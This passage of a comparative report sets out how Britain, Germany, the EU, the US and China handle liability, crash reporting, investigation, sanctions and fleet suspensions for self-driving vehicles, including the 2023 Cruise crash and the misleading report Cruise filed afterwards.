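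Germany caps strict liability claims but has doubled the limits for automated driving, to €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. A victim who can prove fault may claim more under general civil law. The 2021 amendment also removed an exemption for vehicles that can't exceed 20 km/h, which would otherwise have excluded slow driverless shuttles from strict liability.

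A German Level 3 user has less protection than a British user-in-charge if their own car injures them. The keeper's strict liability doesn't cover people who were operating the vehicle, which probably includes the Level 3 user, who is still legally the driver. They may have to rely on separate accident cover or a claim against the manufacturer.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will make claims against manufacturers easier. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It also covers software. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that the car was safe when it left the factory if the defect came from a later update under the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update that the car needed to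 remain safe.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case, and they can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. An insurer that has taken over a victim's rights can also claim under the directive.

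In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Fault-based claims over self-driving vehicles therefore remain mostly a matter of national law.

### Lawsuits and tickets in the United States

No US federal scheme makes an insurer or manufacturer pay automatically after a self-driving crash. Victims sue under state law, usually for negligence or product liability. They have to prove either that the company failed to take reasonable care or that the design, manufacture or warnings were defective. Proving a defect in driving software can require expensive experts. Most cases settle before a court decides.

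US states try to make sure that a company can pay damages if it loses a case. *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (Smith, 2026) found that 38 states had specific rules on liability cover for self-driving vehicles. California requires at least $5 million. Arizona applies its ordinary minimum of $25,000 for one injured person and $50,000 for everyone injured in an accident. California companies can use insurance, self-insurance or a surety bond to show that they can pay damages, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. Victims receive this money only after the company settles or a court finds it liable.

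US states differ on who answers for a traffic offence when nobody is driving. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, Californian police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which it must pass to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no automatic fine. Texas, by contrast, made the owner of the automated driving system the operator for the purposes of traffic law in 2017.

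### Owners, operators and manufacturers in China

Under China's national Road Traffic Safety Law, compulsory insurance pays first, up to 200,000 yuan per accident. The motorist's side is liable for the rest of a pedestrian's losses, but this liability is reduced if the pedestrian was at fault. The law has no specific rule for a car without a driver. A 2021 proposal to add an article on automated driving had not been adopted when Shenzhen and Beijing made their own regulations.

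In Shenzhen, China, if a self-driving car with a driver breaks a traffic rule or is responsible for an accident, the driver faces the penalty and pays compensation. If a fully autonomous car has no driver, its owner or manager is liable instead. Whoever pays compensation can then recover the money from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the accident.

Beijing's regulations, which cover Level 3 and above, leave more questions of liability to national law than Shenzhen's do. The traffic police investigate violations and crashes, and general civil law determines who pays. A victim in Beijing may well claim from the operating company, as in Shenzhen, but the local rules make this less certain in advance.

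### A faulty update injures a pedestrian

Suppose a developer sends its driverless taxis an update that makes them slow to recognise people at crossings, and one of the taxis hits a pedestrian the next day. Nobody has tampered with the taxi, and the pedestrian did nothing wrong.

| Regime | Who compensates the pedestrian | Who answers for the driving | Who may bear the final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
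| Britain, pilot vehicle | Motor insurer | No clear defendant; the operator may lose its special order | Developer or manufacturer, if the insurer can establish its liability |
| Britain, authorised vehicle | Motor insurer | Self-driving entity, through regulatory sanctions | Developer or manufacturer, if the insurer can establish its liability |
| Germany | Keeper and its insurer, without proof of fault | No driver to fine; keeper, manufacturer and supervisor answer for their own duties | Manufacturer, through product liability |
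| EU directive, in all member states | Manufacturer, if the pedestrian claims directly | Outside the directive | Manufacturer, possibly shared with a supplier |
| California | Company or its insurer, after a settlement or judgment | Manufacturer receives a notice of noncompliance | Company or supplier, depending on the court and their contracts |
| Shenzhen | Compulsory insurer, then owner or manager | Owner or manager | Manufacturer or seller, if there was a defect |
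| Beijing | Compulsory insurer, then whoever is responsible under national law | Police decide under local and national rules | Manufacturer or seller, under national product law |

The pedestrian's claim is simplest in Britain and Germany, where nobody has to examine the software before the insurer pays. The insurer would then find it harder to recover the money in Britain than in Germany. The Consumer Protection Act defines a product as goods or electricity, so it may not cover software sent over the air. The producer also has a defence if the defect didn't exist when it supplied the car. A British insurer might therefore have to prove that the developer tested the update carelessly. In Germany, the new directive removes both obstacles for vehicles placed on the market after it starts to apply.

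### A car runs a red light while its user reads

If a car in Britain runs a red light on a road where it is authorised to drive itself, a user who was reading a paperback commits no offence. The vehicle has committed a "traffic infraction", for which the regulator can penalise the self-driving entity. If the user was reading on a mobile phone, the police could still prosecute them for using it. If ministers haven't authorised the car, the user counts as the driver and is liable for running the red light.

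A German Level 3 user would probably also avoid a fine, but for a different reason. Although they remain the driver, a fine requires intent or negligence, and the law lets them turn away from the traffic. They must still be ready to take over when the car signals them to, or when the circumstances make it obvious that they should. A user who ignored other drivers' horns and kept reading could be at fault.

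In California, the person in the driver's seat is the operator, so the police can ticket them. It is less certain how a court would treat a driver who had relied on an approved Level 3 system. Shenzhen's rule is harsher on drivers, who face the penalty even if the system was driving.

### A user ignores a transition demand

If a car on a British motorway asks its user to take over before roadworks and the user ignores every warning, the user loses their immunity when the transition period ends. If the car then crashes, the police can prosecute them as the driver.

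However, because the car must deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, the user keeps the immunity if the car's failure to do so caused the offence. The user would only need enough evidence to raise the point, for example that the car swerved into another lane instead of stopping. The prosecution would then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

Other victims can claim from the motor insurer whether the user or the car was at fault. The user's own compensation could fall because they contributed to the accident. If the car also failed to stop safely, the insurer could try to recover part of the cost from the manufacturer.

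In Germany, a driver who ignores the demand to take over breaches the duty to do so without delay, and the keeper remains strictly liable to other victims. In Shenzhen, the driver pays but can claim against the manufacturer over a defect. A Californian jury could divide responsibility between the user and the manufacturer. In August 2025, a federal jury in Florida similarly assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a fatal 2019 crash and the driver the rest. That car had only driver assistance, so the driver should have been watching the road throughout.

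### Does paying victims first let manufacturers off?

Critics of Britain's approach object that a manufacturer has less reason to prevent crashes if somebody else's insurer pays for them. Supporters reply that insurers will claim the money back from the manufacturer. An insurer has lawyers, engineers and records of similar crashes, so it is better placed than an injured pedestrian to pursue a claim against a manufacturer.

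The reply is convincing for serious injuries, where a single claim may be worth millions, but less so for minor damage. If a software fault causes 200 small collisions that cost £4,000 each, the total is £800,000, but an insurer with 10 of those claims could recover only £40,000 and might spend more than that proving the fault. The manufacturer may therefore pay nothing unless insurers pool their claims or it agrees to settle them together.

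The objection also matters more for private cars than for taxis. A company that develops, owns and insures its taxis pays for their crashes through higher premiums, or directly if it self-insures. When a private car crashes, its owner's premium may rise, but the manufacturer loses money only if the insurer recovers its costs or buyers start avoiding the model.

Making victims sue manufacturers instead would be a poor solution, because many would wait years for compensation and some would give up. Britain could strengthen the manufacturer's incentive by giving insurers prompt access to crash data and by making clear that product liability covers software updates. The Law Commission of England and Wales began a review of product liability law in 2025. Until the law changes, recovery claims are likely to work well for the most serious crashes and poorly for the small, frequent ones.

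## What regulators can see and do once vehicles are on the road

Insurers' recovery claims put little pressure on a developer whose cars cause many small collisions. A regulator can act on the whole pattern of collisions, but it has to find out about them first, and most of the evidence is on the developer's servers.

### Getting the information

Under the 2024 Act, UK ministers can get evidence from a self-driving entity or a no-user-in-charge operator in two ways. An information notice requires the company to hand over specified data or documents by a deadline. An interview notice requires it to produce someone to answer questions. That person can be any current or former worker, including one with no other connection to the UK. If the company doesn't comply, or seems unlikely to, ministers can ask a magistrate for a search warrant. Prosecutors generally can't use interviewees' answers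 against them, except in cases about false or withheld information.

The Department for Transport also expects companies to report traffic infractions routinely. This is difficult because a car that has misread a road sign won't record that it broke the rule. In its 2025 call for evidence, the department asked how a company might work out that its vehicle had committed an infraction. Ministers can make regulations requiring police forces and councils to report incidents as well.

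Ministers must publish a report each year on how authorised vehicles are performing against the safety principles. The first will cover the 12 months after the first authorisation, so if a vehicle is first authorised in late 2027, the report can't appear before late 2028.

In the United States, NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021 under a standing general order, which it relaxed in June 2025. Companies now have five days, instead of one, to report a crash if a self-driving system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and somebody died, went to hospital or was hit while walking or cycling. The five-day deadline also applies to crashes that set off an airbag or leave a vehicle needing a tow. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. NHTSA publishes much of the data, but it doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drove, so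 outsiders can't calculate crash rates from the published data alone.

German law requires the keeper of a driverless vehicle to store data whenever there is a crash, a near miss, a malfunction or an intervention by the technical supervisor. This data includes the vehicle's position, speed and software status, the weather conditions, and any commands sent from outside. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand the data to check that the vehicle is operating safely. Level 3 cars keep a shorter record, mainly of when control passed between the person and the system.

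Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, manufacturers must report safety-critical occurrences to the authorities within a month and send a wider report every year. The draft UN regulation has a similar system, with an initial notification, a short-term report and periodic reports.

Chinese authorities can see some problems without waiting for a report. Under the 2021 trial rules, test vehicles must transmit their position, speed and control mode in real time, and keep data from at least the last 90 seconds before a crash or failure. City platforms collect the live data, so officials can see a taxi stop in the road as it happens, but they still need the company's logs to learn why it stopped.

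### Investigating crashes

The British Act separates investigators who look for causes from officials who impose penalties. Inspectors of automated vehicle incidents will work much like Britain's air, rail and marine accident investigators. They cannot assign blame, and their recommendations are not binding. But they can enter premises without a warrant in urgent cases, and can require the police to let them interview a witness or suspect first.

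The planned enforcement body, which the Department for Transport calls the in-use regulator, will investigate infractions and crashes separately from the inspectors. A "firewall" will stop it obtaining the inspectors' evidence, because engineers will speak more freely about a mistake if what they tell inspectors can't lead to a fine. The drawback is that two teams may have to examine the same car and question the same people.

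In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes without assigning blame and can only recommend changes. NHTSA investigates defects, usually starting with a preliminary evaluation and moving to an engineering analysis if the problem looks real. It then presses the manufacturer for a recall. A recall of driving software rarely requires a garage visit, because the company can send the corrected version over the air.

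Faults have appeared more than once in Waymo's service since it opened to the public. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the company had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed. Waymo vehicles had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

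### Punishing failures

British regulators will be able to choose among three civil sanctions:

- a compliance notice, which tells the company what to do to prevent a repeat;
- a redress notice, which makes it put right or pay for the loss or inconvenience it caused other road users;
- a monetary penalty, which can grow each day until the company fixes a continuing failure.

A single traffic infraction is enough to trigger any of these sanctions, although the department intends to try advice and warnings first. Redress can cover "annoyance", so a company whose taxis block a street could have to compensate people who were in no danger of a collision.

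Ministers have not yet set the maximum fine. The department's call for evidence mentions a percentage of turnover, a fixed sum, or the higher of the two. Data protection law takes the last approach, with a ceiling of £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The definition of turnover could matter more than the percentage. In 2023 Cruise had revenue of about $100 million, while its parent, General Motors, had about $172 billion. A 4% fine would be about $4 million based on Cruise's revenue and nearly $7 billion based on General Motors'. The Act allows ministers to count the turnover of connected companies.

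NHTSA can seek up to roughly $139 million in penalties for a related series of violations, including failures to report crashes. The European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaches the type-approval rules, which is up to €30 million for a fleet of 1,000. California's DMV can use notices of noncompliance as a record of offences when deciding whether to restrict a permit.

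### Stopping or restricting a fleet

Under section 8 of the British Act, ministers can suspend an authorisation without the company's agreement if a vehicle has committed a traffic infraction, broken a condition of its authorisation or stopped meeting the self-driving test. They can also suspend it while they investigate a suspected failure of this kind. The suspension takes effect as soon as they issue the notice. They can instead vary the authorisation, for example by excluding motorways or heavy rain.

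Suspending a taxi fleet is fairly simple because one operator controls the cars. Suspending a self-driving feature in private cars is harder, since the notice may go out while an owner is reading and the car is driving itself on a motorway. The Act requires measures to reduce the chance that people unknowingly use a suspended feature, and preserves the immunity of users who couldn't reasonably have known about the suspension.

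Regulators' main power over pilots at present is over the passenger permit. The Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme* lists the grounds for suspending a permit, which include serious safety concerns, repeated infractions, disruption to traffic and unacceptable delay to an emergency worker. In urgent cases the DVSA can suspend first and hear the operator's objections afterwards. The operator can then ask for a review, but the DVSA reviews its own decision, and several companies objected to the lack of an independent appeal. Local authorities complained that they can't stop a service themselves, even in cases they consider urgent.

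NHTSA can order a recall or go to court, but companies usually recall vehicles before it does either. There is no federal operating permit for it to suspend. California's DMV can suspend a company's permit immediately if it considers the vehicles unsafe. Until this year the DMV had few milder options, but its April 2026 rules let it reduce the size of a fleet or limit where, how fast and in what weather the vehicles drive.

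In Germany, the Federal Motor Transport Authority can revoke a vehicle's operating permit, and the state authority can withdraw approval of its operating area. For a vehicle with EU type approval, national authorities can restrict sales, order a recall or require the manufacturer to correct a serious risk, and the authority that granted the approval can withdraw it.

China's trial rules call for cancelling a vehicle's test permission after a death or serious injury that the testing party is responsible for. Since February 2025 the national ministries have also controlled software updates more tightly. A carmaker must file its updates with the industry ministry and get approval for any that change self-driving functions. It may not use an update to hide a defect that should lead to a recall. So a company can't send a quick fix to Level 3 cars in China as freely as Waymo can update its cars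 in the US.

The largest Chinese fleet failure so far came on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some with passengers inside. Police provisionally blamed a system failure. The press reported the following month that the authorities had stopped issuing new driverless permits. If so, one company's failure also held up its competitors.

### Getting out of the way of fire engines

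A stalled driverless taxi that blocks a fire engine may never appear in a crash report. In July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, called on companies to fix the problem because emergency crews don't bring spare people to move cars. The demand was backed by planned meetings but was not an order. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reported that the US Department of Transportation had "urged" developers to find solutions. NHTSA could still treat the behaviour as a safety defect and seek a recall.

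California requires companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. When officials send an electronic message closing an area, companies must direct their vehicles to leave or avoid it within two minutes. In Britain, an applicant to run a pilot must submit an incident management plan that explains how it will detect an incident, under the government guidance *Interacting with self-driving vehicles*. Ministers also widened the permit rules so that emergency crews can receive information that isn't strictly about safety (Lightwood, 2026, *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*).

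### Which British powers exist today

Most of the British powers described above are not yet in use. Simmons & Simmons noted in July that the government had yet to respond to the evidence it collected on enforcement and investigation.

| British power | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Suspend, vary or withdraw a passenger permit | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Suspend or revoke a pilot vehicle's special order | Available under older law |
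| Prosecute tampering with self-driving software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Prosecute misleading marketing | From 7 January 2027 |
| Fine a permit holder | Awaits the full Act |
| Issue information, interview, compliance, redress and penalty notices | Await the full Act; regulations must also cap the fines |
| Prosecute a company for false or withheld safety information | Awaits the full Act |
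| Suspend an authorisation | Enacted, but no vehicle has one |
| Send in no-blame inspectors | Awaits the full Act and further regulations |

Pilot operators have reporting duties under the conditions of their special orders and permits. According to Burges Salmon's *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and automated passenger service pilot guidance*, they must report safety incidents immediately, submit a fuller report within 30 days and provide periodic data after that. A regulator that doubts a report can threaten to stop the pilot, but has few milder options.

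### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath the car. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met state and federal officials the next day. Accounts differ on what the officials saw. The DMV said the video it was shown ended at the first stop, and that it later learned of the dragging from another agency. Lawyers hired by Cruise to review its conduct found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection, and had let it "speak for itself" without mentioning the dragging. Cruise's written crash report to NHTSA, which left out the dragging, is much clearer evidence of what the company failed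 to disclose.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 October 2023 | Cruise briefs officials and files its first crash report with NHTSA |
| 13 October | The DMV receives the full video |
| 16 October | NHTSA opens an investigation into how Cruise vehicles behave near pedestrians |
| 24 October | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits, citing both unsafe vehicles and misrepresentation |
| 26 October | Cruise stops driverless operation across the US |
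| November | Cruise recalls 950 vehicles to change the software |
| June 2024 | The Public Utilities Commission approves a $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports |
| November 2024 | Cruise admits filing a false report and pays a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement |

The penalties came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a project on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did far more harm to Cruise, which never reopened its driverless service to the public. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

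The DMV acted fairly quickly, 11 days after it got the full video. It could have acted sooner if Cruise had described the dragging at their first meeting. NHTSA had the crash report from the start, but there was no permit that it could suspend.

### The same crash under British law

Suppose the whole 2024 Act had been in force, the taxi had been authorised, and Cruise had been both the self-driving entity and the licensed operator.

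The written report would closely match the offence in section 24, which a company commits if it gives ministers information that is false or misleading in a way that matters to the safety of its vehicles. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that Cruise meant to deceive, but to use the statutory defence Cruise would have to prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. That would be difficult because its staff knew about the dragging before they filed the report.

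The meeting would make a weaker case, because if Cruise did play the whole video, it could argue that it had provided the information and the connection had failed. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if a regulation or information notice had required a full account, because failing to provide required safety information is a separate offence.

The individual whom Cruise had nominated as responsible for the information could be imprisoned for up to five years, unless they could prove their own diligence. So could any senior manager who had consented to the offence or connived in it. Cruise would face an unlimited fine. If a court convicted Cruise, ministers couldn't also impose a civil penalty on it for the same conduct.

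The 14-year offence in section 25 probably wouldn't apply, even though the pedestrian was seriously injured, because the injury came before the misleading report. The offence covers cases in which honest information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures somebody. If Cruise had kept its taxis running and another had dragged a second person a week later, the offence could apply.

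Ministers could also have suspended the authorisation on 3 October, on suspicion alone. The human driver caused the first impact, but setting off with somebody under the car would very likely count as a traffic infraction. Ministers would still have needed to know that it had happened. An official who believes they have seen the whole video has no reason to send a notice asking for the rest, so the duty to volunteer accurate information matters more here than the power to demand it.

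None of this protects the public during today's pilots. If a pilot operator filed a similar report this month, the DVSA could suspend its permit over the safety concerns, but prosecutors would have to rely on the general law on fraud.

### Calling driver assistance "self-driving"

Regulators also police what companies tell their customers, since a driver who thinks the car can drive itself may stop watching the road. Britain's upcoming advertising rules restrict eight terms, including "self-driving" and "drive itself". Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) explains that "automated" and "autonomous" are restricted only when they describe the vehicle as a whole, so a carmaker can still advertise "autonomous emergency braking".

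Section 79 creates a wider offence for any commercial message likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorised vehicle can safely drive itself. For instance, an advert that uses the name "Autopilot" and shows the driver asleep could be criminal, even though the name isn't on the list. Both offences carry up to two years in prison, and directors can be liable too. The Competition and Markets Authority can separately fine a business up to 10% of its global turnover under consumer law, without going to court first.

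California has restricted such claims for longer. A state law in force since 2023 bars manufacturers and dealers from describing driver assistance in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car is autonomous. The state's DMV had already accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". An administrative judge ruled against Tesla in late 2025 and proposed suspending its licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV instead gave Tesla time to change its marketing, and announced in February 2026 that the company had done so.

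That case took more than three years, largely because the DMV had to show that the names were misleading. A British prosecutor dealing with "Full Self-Driving" would only have to show that the seller used a listed term for an unauthorised car, although the seller would have a few narrow defences. But a seller could easily avoid the list by using a new term, and Britain would then face the same dispute as California over whether the term confuses people.

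### Is it better to act after the event?

Supporters of the American approach argue that approval before sale works better for brakes than for software. A company may change its driving software every few weeks, and an authority that had to approve each version would either delay safety fixes or approve them without much scrutiny. Some faults also appear only after millions of miles, and testers are unlikely to encounter every unusual layout of traffic cones on a test track.

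The objection to acting only after something goes wrong is that people are exposed to the fault first, including pedestrians who never agreed to take part. An over-the-air update can correct a whole fleet overnight, but it can also put the same new fault into every car. Regulators who act after the event also depend on the company to tell them what happened, as the Cruise case showed.

The larger the fleet, the more risk the public bears before a regulator stops a faulty service. Suppose that takes 22 days, as it did for the DMV, and each car drives 100 miles a day. A pilot of 15 cars would cover 33,000 miles, and a fleet of 3,000 would cover 6.6 million. If the fault causes one serious injury per million miles, the pilot would probably injure nobody, while the larger fleet would probably injure six or seven people.

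The case for acting afterwards is therefore good for software changes in a fleet whose safety record already justifies its size, but poor for a new company that wants to launch with thousands of cars. Acting afterwards also requires an authority that gets prompt, honest data and can stop the vehicles itself. California comes closest to that today. Britain's Act would do more to make companies report honestly, but its pilots may start carrying passengers without a driver before the offences meant to enforce this are in force.
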